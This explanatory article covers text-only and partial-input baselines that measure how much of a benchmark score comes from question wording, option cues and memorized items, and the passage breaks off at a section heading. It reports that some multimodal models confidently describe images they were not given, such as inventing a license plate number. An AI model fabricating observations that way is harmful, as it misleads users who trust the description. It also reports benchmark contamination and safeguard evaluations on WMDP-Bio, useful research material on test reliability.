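# Text-only baselines: checking how much of a benchmark score comes from question wording and difficulty

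## What a text-only baseline measures

A text-only baseline is a model that does the same benchmark task as the systems being tested but receives only the question material. Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks test how well a system uses an extra input, such as an X-ray, a video, a passage of text, or the internal activity of another model. If the baseline scores well, some of the benchmark's points do not depend on that extra input.

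### Items, signals and shortcuts

An *item* is one benchmark question, with its answer options and any attached material. For example, an item might consist of a chest X-ray, the question "Is there fluid around the lung?" and the options "yes" and "no". The *intended signal* is the input whose use the designers want to test. In this example, it is the X-ray.

A *shortcut* is any pattern that lets a model score without the intended signal. For example, the answer to most questions about lung fluid might be "yes". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines the term slightly more narrowly, as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails in harder conditions such as real use. The wider sense is more useful here because some shortcuts also work in real use. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and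 colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a visual question about the height of a refrigerator, which a language model can answer from general knowledge of refrigerators.

An *artefact* is a shortcut that comes from the way people wrote, sampled or filtered the dataset. Brown and colleagues report that more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos, have the answer "2". A model can learn this pattern without learning anything about rooms or furniture.

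A text-only score can be compared with two simpler baselines. *Chance* is the score from picking at random among the options, so 25% when there are four. The *majority baseline* is the score from always giving the most frequent answer, either overall or for each question type. On the VSI-Bench counting questions, always answering "2" would be correct more than half the time. A text-only baseline can use both this skew and the wording of each question, so it is usually harder to beat.

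To find such patterns, the baseline generally has to train on items with known answers, but many benchmarks have only a test set. Researchers can use *k-fold cross-validation* to train and test on that same set. They split the items into k parts, train a model on all but one, predict the answers in the remaining part, and repeat until every item has a prediction from a model that never trained on it. With k = 5 and the 5,130 items of VSI-Bench, each round trains on 4,104 items and predicts the answers to the other 1,026.

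### Two kinds of benchmark

In most benchmarks the label is the answer to the question. When the question is about an image, video or passage, its text can leak that answer. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six visual benchmarks, and four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. This was a *blind run*, in which the evaluated model itself answers without the intended signal. A text-only baseline can also be a separate, much smaller model that never had the signal.

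In other benchmarks, the label is whether a particular language model will answer a trivia question correctly. Predicting this before the model answers is called *correctness prediction*. The intended signal here is the model's *hidden states*, the vectors of numbers it computes internally while it reads and writes. For instance, when a model reads a question about the year of Thabo Mbeki's birth, each of its layers produces one such vector at the last word.

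Researchers read hidden states with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from those vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its limits. The method draws heavily on neuroscience, where researchers apply similar classifiers to brain scans to work out what information a brain represents at a given moment (*Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026).

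A probe for correctness can be very simple. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded a model's hidden state at the end of each question, before it had produced any of its answer, and then let it answer and graded the result. They averaged the hidden states for the questions it got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages:

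w = μ(right) − μ(wrong)

The score of a new question is how far its hidden state lies along the direction w. A high score predicts a correct answer.

The usual measure for such scores is *AUROC*, the chance that a predictor scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect predictor gives 1. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on hidden states reached 0.683, so given a random case where the model was right and another where it was wrong, the probe ranks them correctly about 68% of the time. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't reward a predictor for always choosing the more common outcome. If a model answers 80% of items correctly, a predictor that always predicts "right" has an accuracy of 80% but an AUROC of only 0.5.

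In correctness prediction, the text can reveal how difficult a question is. *Item difficulty* is how often models or people in general get an item wrong, regardless of the state of the particular model or person being tested. Almost any language model can name the capital of France, but far fewer know which country won the men's team gymnastics gold in 1948. A predictor that can tell from the text which question is harder will often predict correctly whether a model gets each one right, even without access to the model's hidden states.

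In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the rate of correct answers was 62%, 33% and 20% in three categories of question, so the category alone gave much of the information about whether an answer was correct. A probe on the hidden states was at most about three percentage points more accurate than the best predictor built from the prompt, a difference within the noise of the experiment.

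Such a comparison uses two separate predictors, whereas the *incremental gain* is the rise in score from adding the intended signal to a predictor that already has the text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, for example, adding hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.05 over a baseline that already used features of the question and the model's own output probabilities.

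Difficulty works as a shortcut because models tend to fail on the same items. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) compared three models of similar size and found that pairs of them were both right or both wrong on roughly 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. They describe a hidden state as a mixture of public features, which any model could extract from the question, and private ones, such as whether this model retrieved the fact. A probe may score well by using either kind. In the experiments of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, a classifier on the question text slightly beat the probe on the trivia dataset used to train both, but the probe generalized better to other sets of factual questions.

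### The origin in natural language inference

The check became well known through natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true ("entailment"), false ("contradiction") or neither ("neutral"). The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) holds about 570,000 such pairs, with captions of Flickr photographs as premises. MultiNLI takes its premises from other genres, including fiction, letters and telephone speech. For both datasets, crowd workers saw a premise and wrote a hypothesis to fit each label.

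The label describes a relation between two sentences, so a model given only one of them should do no better than the majority baseline. In 2018 two groups tested this by hiding the premise. Visual question answering already had question-only baselines by then, and other researchers had reached the best score on a story-completion test with a classifier that used only the style of the two candidate endings, not the story.

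Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, started from InferSent, a competitive neural model of the time that turns each sentence into a vector and passes the vector pair to a classifier. They kept only the hypothesis half and trained it on hypotheses and labels alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, a simpler off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. Both models scored far above the majority baseline.

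| Accuracy (%) | Majority baseline | fastText, hypothesis only | InferSent encoder, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | about 35 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MultiNLI, other genres | about 35 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

A program that used almost no information about word order came within about three points of the neural network, so the cues were mostly in the choice of words.

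Poliak and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, and it beat the majority-class baseline on six. On the other four, it learned to give the most frequent label. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two datasets for which people had been asked to write hypotheses. But it also did well on a dataset that researchers had converted automatically from another task, where it scored 86.6%, compared with 65.4% for the majority baseline and 80.6% for the best published result of any model.

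### Where the cues came from

Writing three hypotheses for every caption is tedious, and the crowd workers seem to have settled on a few shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues illustrate them with a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For entailment, the worker made the caption vaguer, writing that there are "at least three people" on the dock. For neutral, the worker added a purpose, writing that the woman sells the sticks "to help provide for her family". For contradiction, the worker added a "not", writing that she is not taking money for the sticks.

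Across hundreds of thousands of pairs, such habits become statistics. One can measure them by counting how often a word w occurs with a label l:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

With three balanced labels, an uninformative word appears with each label about 33% of the time. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) found 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in the SNLI training data, all labelled "contradiction". *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that 85.2% of the hypotheses containing "video games" are contradictions. Mentions of sleep also signal contradiction, because the photographs mostly show people doing things and the easiest way to contradict an activity is to say the person is asleep.

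The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. Gururangan and colleagues found that the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. They also traced some of the workers' habits to the instructions. The sample premise described two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers included "animals outdoors" for entailment and "to catch a stick" for neutral. The workers went on to use the same kinds of generic nouns and purpose clauses. Even so, no single word accounts for much of the score, because the most revealing words are not very frequent and the workers had many different ways of writing hypotheses.

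Some cues did not come from crowd workers, and some were not flaws. In a dataset built by swapping words for paraphrases, Poliak and colleagues suspected that bad grammar was revealing the label. They checked samples by hand and found that 88% of 50 hypotheses the model had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 it had correctly labelled as not entailed. In the automatically converted dataset with the 86.6% score, the model could tell that "experts" are sentient and that a "campaign" is not, which is knowledge about the world. They did not count this as wrong, but such items are still a weak test of inference from a premise.

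The check remains in use. Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model from 2020, on SNLI and got 61.6% accuracy from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% with the premise. Newer datasets can pass the check. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, two models given only the hypothesis had F1 scores of 21–29%, below the 33.3% of random guessing. F1 combines precision and recall.

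### Datasets written by language models

Language models now write much of the text that crowd workers used to write. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, tested whether model-written text shows fewer signs of shortcuts. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B essentially the same instructions as the SNLI workers, along with a third of the SNLI training premises. They then trained BERT, a standard text classifier, on the resulting hypotheses alone.

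It scored 96% on the hypotheses from GPT-4, 91% on those from Llama 2 and 86% on those from Mistral, compared with 72% on the human ones. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs by hand, they agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than for SNLI itself, so poor labels do not explain the GPT-4 result. But GPT-4's hypotheses were repetitive. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its contradictions.

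The patterns in machine-written hypotheses also resemble those in human ones. A classifier trained only on human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on new human examples. In a longer version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), Proebsting and Poliak limited the input to the ten most informative words. With only those words, accuracy exceeded 60% on each machine-written set but barely beat the majority baseline on SNLI. These results are for unfiltered output from 2023 models, so they don't settle how a newer model with careful quality control would do, but they show that a text-only baseline is still worth running when a model replaces the crowd workers.

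### What follows from a high score

A model that sees only the hypothesis scores 69% on SNLI, so those 69 points don't require the premise. The best full model at the time scored 89.3%, about 20 points more than this particular baseline. This comparison describes the benchmark, not how the full model reached its score. The full model may have used the premise on every item, including those where it didn't need to.

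A text-only baseline shows how well a model can score from artefacts, but not whether a model given the full input relies on them. Román Jaimes argues that any SNLI score between 33.3% and 61.6% likely rests on spurious correlations, but a model could also score in that range by reading both sentences and reasoning badly. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) describes a person who has to learn the task without premises and must rely on the artefacts, because there is nothing else to learn from. Given both sentences, the same person may still learn to do the task properly. Finding out whether a trained model relies on artefacts or has learned the task takes a separate experiment, and *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) found that the result varies with the task and the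 data.

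## Deciding what the baseline may see

To design a text-only baseline, researchers first write down the claim they want the benchmark score to support, then withhold only the input that the claim is about. If the claim is "this model reads charts", the baseline gets the question and the options but no chart. If the claim is as vague as "this model is good at medicine", researchers can't tell what to withhold, because the claim is about text as much as images.

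The same text can be a shortcut for one claim and a legitimate input for another. For example, the wording of a chart question affects how hard it is for people, so a model that predicts difficulty is doing the task properly when it reads the wording. Khan (2026), in *Using Vision + Language Models to Predict Item Difficulty*, asked GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to estimate the proportion of people who answered each of 154 questions correctly. The questions came from tests of how well people read charts. The model's average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.338 when it saw only the question and options, 0.282 when it saw only the image of the chart, and 0.224 when it saw both.

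Adding the text to the image therefore cut the error by about 0.06, a real improvement for this task. But the errors are large. If the true proportions ranged evenly from 0 to 1, always guessing 0.5 would give an average error of 0.25, which is lower than the model's error from either input alone. Khan doesn't report the error of a constant guess, so it is unclear how much the model learned from the text.

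### Defining a shortcut by its effect

Brown and colleagues argue that a pattern should count as a shortcut, whatever its origin, if it makes the visual input redundant in a task designed to measure visual understanding. In their refrigerator question, the model's knowledge of typical heights (about 150–180 cm) is correct, but it is still a shortcut if the benchmark is meant to test measurement from images.

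Their second example asks whether some object or the lamp is closer to the desk. "The lamp" might usually be correct because people put lamps on desks, or because of how the designers sampled the scenes. Only the first pattern would help a model in a real office, but both count as shortcuts because they let the model answer without looking at the picture.

One objection is that world knowledge is part of competence. A person estimating a height from a photograph would think about how tall refrigerators usually are, and a doctor reading a scan would consider the patient's age. This is a good reason to be careful about the claim. The benchmark should reward knowledge of typical sizes if the claim is "this model gives good estimates of the size of household objects", but not if the claim is "this model measures objects in images". The objection doesn't show that a benchmark can support the second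 claim when a model without the images does nearly as well.

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar definition to medical images but judge each item separately. A chest tube in an X-ray may be what the question asks about, or it may reveal that doctors have already treated the patient. Age and sex may be necessary for a diagnosis or may just happen to point to the answer. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which. This is slower than applying Brown and colleagues' rule, which only requires checking whether a model can answer without the image, but it avoids treating every useful piece of patient history as a flaw.

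### Choosing among partial inputs

The standard text-only baseline, which gets the question and options, gives the best single estimate of what a model can do without the intended signal. But it doesn't show whether the points come from artefacts, world knowledge or hints in the question. To find out, researchers have to remove more of the input.

An *options-only baseline* removes the question as well, leaving only the answer options. The model can still score by using patterns in how people wrote the options, identifying which option is true, or recalling the item from its training data. In a benchmark with no image or passage, such as a law exam, the model is supposed to use the question, so the options-only baseline is the main check.

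A model that sees only the question has to produce an answer itself. On items that never had options, such as a question about the height of a refrigerator, this is the same as the standard baseline. On multiple-choice items, it also shows whether the model needed the options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, in which the model DeepSeek v3 chose the correct option but gave a wrong answer when it saw only the question.

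Researchers can also reduce each item to a few features, such as its question type, its length and the objects it mentions. Brown and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features like these and got 75.5% on CV-Bench, a benchmark of visual questions, where the majority baseline is 43.1%. On VSI-Bench the classifier got 43.5%, compared with a majority baseline of 34.0%. The advantage of this method is that researchers can see which cues matter. In the VSI-Bench questions about object size, a single feature, the average size of the object, accounted for nearly all of the classifier's predictive power. In the CV-Bench questions about depth, "keyboard" and "clothes" were the correct answer every time they came up.

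When a benchmark combines several datasets, the name of the dataset can also help a baseline guess the answer. Wang and colleagues found that the correct option was longer than all the others in 38.5% of items from one medical dataset, MedThinkVQA, but in only 13.3% of items from another, AMBOSS. A baseline given the dataset's name can learn when the longest option is more likely to be correct. But the evaluated model usually doesn't get the name, so the baseline may score points using information the model never had. It is safer to give the main baseline only what appears in the evaluated model's prompt, and to report any run with extra metadata separately.

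### Medical questions without the image

Wang and colleagues tested several of these partial inputs on 7,706 multiple-choice questions with images from six medical datasets, including the image quizzes of two leading medical journals. Thirteen configurations of open models answered every question in four conditions, with some models counted twice, once with step-by-step thinking and once without.

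| What the models received | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63 |
| Question and options | 53.96 |
| Image and options | 43.84 |
| Options only | 29.71 |
| Chance | about 22 |

Removing the image lowered scores by about 9 points, while removing the question lowered them by about 19. The image added 14 points when the models had only the options, but 9 when they also had the question, so some of the information in the image must also be in the question. As with the hypothesis-only results on SNLI, this doesn't show that the models ignore the image when they have it.

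The researchers also trained a small language model to guess from the options, the dataset's name and simple counts such as the length of each option. It scored 38.12% on 3,743 held-out items. That is more than the 29.71% in the table, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of training from that of the extra metadata. The model's accuracy also varied a lot between datasets, with 57.78% on MedThinkVQA and 26.46% on MedXpertQA-MM, although chance is 20% on both. On MedThinkVQA, a second model trained with the question as well scored slightly lower, at 54.72%. A baseline with more input can do worse in practice, so running more than one is worthwhile.

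To find out which cues in the options mattered, Wang and colleagues edited them and tested the models again, this time with the image and question in place. They edited three kinds of item:

- In 306 items the correct option was the longest, so they lengthened one or two of the wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 6.58 points.
- In 101 items a wrong option contained a word such as "always", "never" or "only", which makes an option easy to rule out. Accuracy fell by 3.50 points when they reworded it.
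- In 101 items wording about a location, direction, source or the like set the correct option apart. Accuracy fell by 4.77 points when they evened this out.

These losses apply to items the researchers chose because they had the cue, so the effect on the whole benchmark would be smaller. The effect also depends on the model. Lengthening the wrong options lowered GPT-5.4's score by 1.8 points and the score of Qwen3.5-2B, a much smaller model, by 10.7.

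Another possible explanation is that the longer wrong options were more convincing. To test this, the researchers shortened only the correct option. Models that saw only the options then chose it 6.79 points less often. In 21 items where shortening changed no text, the difference was 0.27 points. Length therefore probably accounts for a good part of the drop, although shortening an option can also remove some of its meaning. Wang and colleagues used these findings to build a cleaned subset of 1,000 items.

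### Answering without the question

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, ran the options-only check on 17 open models and six text benchmarks. The benchmarks were MMLU (a general knowledge test), two similar tests in Chinese, two sets of school science questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a text. They left out chat models because these may refuse to answer without a question.

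On HellaSwag, where chance is 25%, InternLM-2.5-7B scored 74.9% from the answer options alone and 89.2% when it also saw the question. Qwen2-72B scored above 50% on four of the six benchmarks from the options alone. But in subjects such as algebra and logic, where the options are often all numbers or all "true" and "false", every model scored close to chance.

Cao and colleagues then looked for the cause. Shuffling the options made almost no difference. The average score on the harder of the two science sets went from 38.37% to 38.19%. When they replaced only the wrong options with wrong options from other questions, Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%, which is still above chance. They concluded that the main cause is contamination, meaning that the models had been trained on the test items and had memorized which options went together.

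To support this, they trained Llama-2-7B on MMLU test items from 15 subjects. Its options-only score rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects, and from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others. Memorizing test items can therefore raise an options-only score a lot, but this may not have happened in the released models, whose training data the researchers couldn't inspect. Swapping the wrong options destroys any pattern among the original four, so a model that relied on such patterns would lose points too.

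Other evidence suggests that contamination is only part of the explanation. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on held-out items. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong ones. Adding them made random guessing less successful but seems to have given the model more cues. On MMMU-Pro, a visual benchmark with ten options, the trained model scored 51% with neither the image nor the question. Chandak and colleagues regard such scores as lower bounds, since a better model might find more cues.

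*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested for memorization more directly, using a public bank of exam questions for Ukrainian judges. After Ovcharov removed the items that one model could guess, GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of the remaining 8,128 correctly without seeing the question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 49.3%. Ovcharov then hid one wrong option in each of a sample of items and asked Gemini to reproduce it. Gemini did so almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, so it may have seen some of the bank. But without the question, it answered those items no more accurately than the others.

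A more likely explanation is that strong models recognize real law. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one changes "minor" to "various", which is not the civil code's wording. A model may also infer the hidden question from the options. *BenchMarker* (2026) treats this as less of a problem than relying on superficial cues.

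Before drawing any such conclusion, researchers need to rule out a simpler cause. A model that prefers one answer position will beat chance if the correct answer is often there. Ovcharov calculates what this habit alone would earn:

habit = q(A)·g(A) + q(B)·g(B) + q(C)·g(C) + q(D)·g(D)

Here q is how often the model picks each position and g is how often the correct answer is there. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the question, and its preference for position A explains most of the margin above chance. It chose A on 92% of items, and A was correct on 29% of all items, so this habit alone would give a score of 28.7%. GPT-5.6 spreads its choices almost evenly across positions, so its habit would give 25.0%. The other 26.5 points of its score must come from the content of the options.

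The format of the options determines whether they can leak anything. Ovcharov ran the same check on LEXam, another set of law exams, and the models scored at chance. LEXam's options are references such as "i and iii", which point to statements in the question and mean nothing without it.

### Options-only scores on safety benchmarks

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its original multiple-choice version has one true answer among several false ones. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on this version without seeing the question. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* explains part of the reason. The benchmark's designers had written many answers as paraphrases of each other to help with grading free-form responses. If two options mean the same thing, neither can be the only correct one, so a model can rule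 out both. The designers released a new version with one true and one false answer per question.

The new version also has cues. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) described each answer by six features, including length, amount of hedging and number of negations. A simple classifier using only these features picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Chandak and colleagues' trained model, which read the full text of both answers, reached 83%. According to the paper's project page, the six-feature classifier scored higher than 16 of the 18 models on a public TruthfulQA leaderboard in September 2026. The comparison is loose because those models were answering the questions.

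Negation is the strongest cue. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false answers. Namjoo and colleagues note that this is partly natural, since the questions are about misconceptions and the right reply is often "no". Negation is still a shortcut under the effect rule, because it works even when the classifier has never seen the question.

The problem is much larger in HaluEval QA, which tests whether models can spot made-up answers. The made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, and the same six features give an AUROC of 0.973. In HaluBench, a newer benchmark, 10,000 of the 14,900 items come from HaluEval QA, and on those the AUROC is 0.971. A detector that only flagged long answers would score very well on both.

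WMDP-Bio consists of four-option questions about biology relevant to biological weapons. Researchers use it to check whether a safeguard has removed such knowledge from a model, so a high score suggests that the safeguard failed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which tests whether filtering the training data keeps this knowledge out, reports that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The study's own unfiltered model was trained only until it reached about 50%. A model that knew nothing about the subject could come close to that by choosing the longest answers, and its safeguard would appear to have failed.

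The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other language models could guess from the options, which left 868. They also made a 1,076-question version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. The two versions sometimes gave different results. When the researchers attacked the filtered models by altering their internal states, scores rose on the multiple-choice version but not on the other. They suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. If they had used only the multiple-choice version, they might have concluded that the attack had recovered dangerous knowledge.

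### Matching the input to the claim

The table lists some common claims, with the input to withhold for each and what the baseline still receives.

| Claim | Withhold | Give the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads charts or medical images | The image | Question and options |
| The model can tell whether one sentence follows from another | The premise | The hypothesis |
| The model knows the subject of a multiple-choice exam | The question | The options |
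| The model can tell true answers to a question from false ones | The question | The answers |
| A model's hidden states show whether it will answer correctly | The hidden states | Question and any options |
| Seeing the chart helps predict how hard a question is for people | The chart | Question and options |
| The wording helps predict how hard a chart question is for people | Question and options | The chart |

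## Choosing and training the baseline model

A text-only baseline reveals only the shortcuts its model can find. A weak model may score close to chance on a benchmark that a better one could largely solve without the images. Several baselines are therefore worth running, from guessing rules that take minutes to language models trained on the benchmark's own items.

### Six kinds of baseline

The table lists the usual choices, roughly from weakest to strongest. A *zero-shot* model answers without any training on the benchmark. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further, here on some of the benchmark's items.

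| Baseline | What it can use | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Nothing but the number of options | Every pattern |
| Majority answer per question type | Uneven answers within a type | Differences between questions of the same type |
| Word counts with logistic regression | Words that go with certain answers | Word order, general knowledge |
| Random forest on hand-made features | Lengths, numbers, object names and combinations of these | Any cue the researchers didn't think of |
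| Zero-shot language model | General knowledge, memorized items | Patterns specific to the benchmark |
| Fine-tuned language model | Most of the above | Patterns too rare or complex to learn from the available items |

Chance accuracy is easy to miscalculate when items have different numbers of options. The expected score from random guessing is the average, across all items, of one divided by the item's number of options. On CV-Bench this is 41.8%, because many questions have only two options.

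The majority baseline can be surprisingly strong when researchers calculate it for each type of question. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Always answering "no" scores 52.0%. But the questions are of three types:

- 1,752 ask whether a particular finding is present, and the answer to 1,102 of them is "yes".
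- 100 ask whether there is any acute abnormality, and the answer is always "no".
- 696 ask whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray, and the answer to 576 of them is "no".

Giving the most frequent answer for each type would get 1,778 questions right (1,102 + 100 + 576), or 69.8%. The best of the five multimodal systems, Gemma-4-26B, scored 68.8% with the X-rays. Lotfinia and colleagues warn that this pooled score includes questions that don't need the image. They also report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on "yes" items and the accuracy on "no" items, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

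The next step up is a classifier that counts words. The usual weighting is TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that appear in few texts:

weight of word w in a text = (count of w in the text) × log(N / n(w))

Here N is the number of texts and n(w) is how many of them contain w. Logistic regression learns a coefficient for each word, adds up the weighted coefficients and converts the sum into a probability. On multiple-choice items, predicting the letter of the correct option is pointless if the options are in random order. Researchers can instead treat each option as a separate example, labelled "correct" or "incorrect", and choose the one with the highest probability of being correct. The question's words then add about the same amount to every option's sum, so they matter only if researchers add features that pair question words with option words.

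Such classifiers take little compute, and their coefficients show which words predict the answer. They can also perform almost as well as a neural network, as fastText did on SNLI.

A *random forest* trains many decision trees on random samples of the data and combines their predictions. It can use numbers and combinations of cues, but researchers have to choose the features. Brown and colleagues trained one that scored 61.4 on the VSI-Bench questions about object size by relying on typical sizes, compared with 29.9 for always giving the most frequent answer. Dishwashers in the dataset average 90.4 cm with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, so their size can usually be estimated well without the video. Radiators average 146.3 cm with a standard deviation of 110.4 cm, and the forest is much less accurate on them.

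A zero-shot language model can estimate roughly how big a dishwasher is without any training items, but it can't tell that the answer to most of the counting questions is "2". Fine-tuning lets the model combine its general knowledge with patterns specific to the benchmark. Many papers use only a zero-shot baseline, usually a blind run of the evaluated models. For example, *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) withheld the image, the question or both, and found that models get more useful information from the question than from the image.

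### Why the score is a lower bound

Suppose someone knew exactly how likely each answer was, given only the text of an item. The best they could do is choose the likeliest answer every time:

best text-only accuracy = average over items of the largest p(answer | text)

Nobody knows these probabilities, so every real baseline only approximates them. Its score on new items can't be higher than this limit, except by luck on a small test set. It may be much lower if the model is too small, there are too few training items or the features are badly chosen.

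A high score therefore proves that a model can score at least that well from the text alone, but a low score is only weak evidence that the benchmark is free of shortcuts. Brown and colleagues make this point about their own method and add that no text-only model can find a shortcut that involves the image. For example, X-rays from one hospital might carry a visible label, and the answer to questions about lung fluid might usually be "yes" for that hospital. A multimodal model could learn this pattern, but a text-only baseline could not detect it because it never sees the label.

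### The Test-set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues designed a procedure, the Test-set Stress-Test, for benchmarks that have no training set. It applies cross-validation, with five randomly chosen parts called folds, to the fine-tuning of a language model:

1. Remove the images or videos, and keep the questions, options and correct answers.
2. In each round, fine-tune Qwen2-7B, a text-only language model with about 7 billion parameters, on four of the folds.
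3. Give it the items in the fifth fold and score each one. On a multiple-choice item, the score is the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. On an item with a numerical answer, it is a measure of how close the model's number is to the correct one.

Training on test items is acceptable here because the trained model is used only to measure the benchmark. It is normally cheating, since it makes a model look more capable than it is. The procedure scores the whole benchmark and each item, so designers can see which items are most at risk of being answered from the question text alone.

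The table shows the results from the October 2026 revision of the paper. Both columns are scores for Qwen2-7B without the images or videos.

| Benchmark | Content | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Spatial questions about videos | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | Spatial questions about images | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar | Mixed questions, selected because they need the image | 24.2 | 29.5 |
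| VideoMME | General questions about videos | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 34.2 | 33.6 |

The VSI-Bench result shows why training matters. The zero-shot model scored 24.7, well below the 34.0 from always giving the most frequent answer to each type of question. Researchers who ran only the zero-shot model would have concluded that the text reveals almost nothing about the answers. After training, the same model scored 42.7. About half of the gain brings it up to the majority baseline of 34.0, but the other half has to come from differences between questions of the same type.

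These patterns extend beyond the test set. Brown and colleagues also fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions generated from other scenes with the same templates. Its score on VSI-Bench without the video rose from about 26 to 44.7. A developer who trained on similar questions could get the same boost without intending to game the benchmark.

On MMMU, by contrast, fine-tuning Qwen2-7B didn't help, yet GPT-4o, a much larger model, correctly answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. Brown and colleagues conclude that success on MMMU comes from knowledge the model already had, not from patterns in the test set. This is plausible, although a stronger model than Qwen2-7B might still find some patterns. The MMMU results also show that a fine-tuned small model isn't always the strongest baseline, and that the gain from fine-tuning is not a substitute for the text-only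 score itself.

The random forest did nearly as well as the fine-tuned language model on the two spatial benchmarks, scoring 43.0 on VSI-Bench and 56.1 on CV-Bench. Both benchmarks use fixed question templates, so the right features are easy to extract. Hand-made features would probably capture less on questions that people wrote freely.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Asadi and colleagues' Mirage study used both blind runs and a trained baseline. In the blind runs, the researchers removed the images or videos but left the prompts unchanged, including the instruction to use the image. Their mirage score is the model's accuracy without the images or videos divided by its accuracy with them.

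The name comes from the models' habit of describing images they were not given. The researchers wrote 200 questions that need an image and sent them without one. On average, leading models of late 2025 confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked for the number on a license plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate, "BYR 3342".

Asadi and colleagues trained their baseline on *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a chest X-ray benchmark with around 696,000 four-option questions based on about 160,000 X-ray studies. GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' reports, without the X-rays. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with about 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the training questions, also without the X-rays. They ran the training on a single desktop-sized machine.

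On the private test set, this model outscored every leading multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Its explanations described the missing X-rays and were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

The three radiology residents in Pal and colleagues' own study scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3% on a sample of 200 cases, but they hadn't practised on 100,000 questions from the same generator, and neither had the general-purpose models. A resident who had might also have learned which answers GPT-4o tends to make correct. The result is strong evidence that a high score on this benchmark doesn't require an X-ray, but we can infer little from it about skill in radiology.

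Pal and colleagues had checked their questions carefully in other ways. Radiologists reviewed samples, and in all but one of 200 cases the question matched the X-ray. But a question can match its X-ray and still give away the answer. All eight models they tested were multimodal, so the evaluation could not show whether this happened.

### How the prompt changes a blind run

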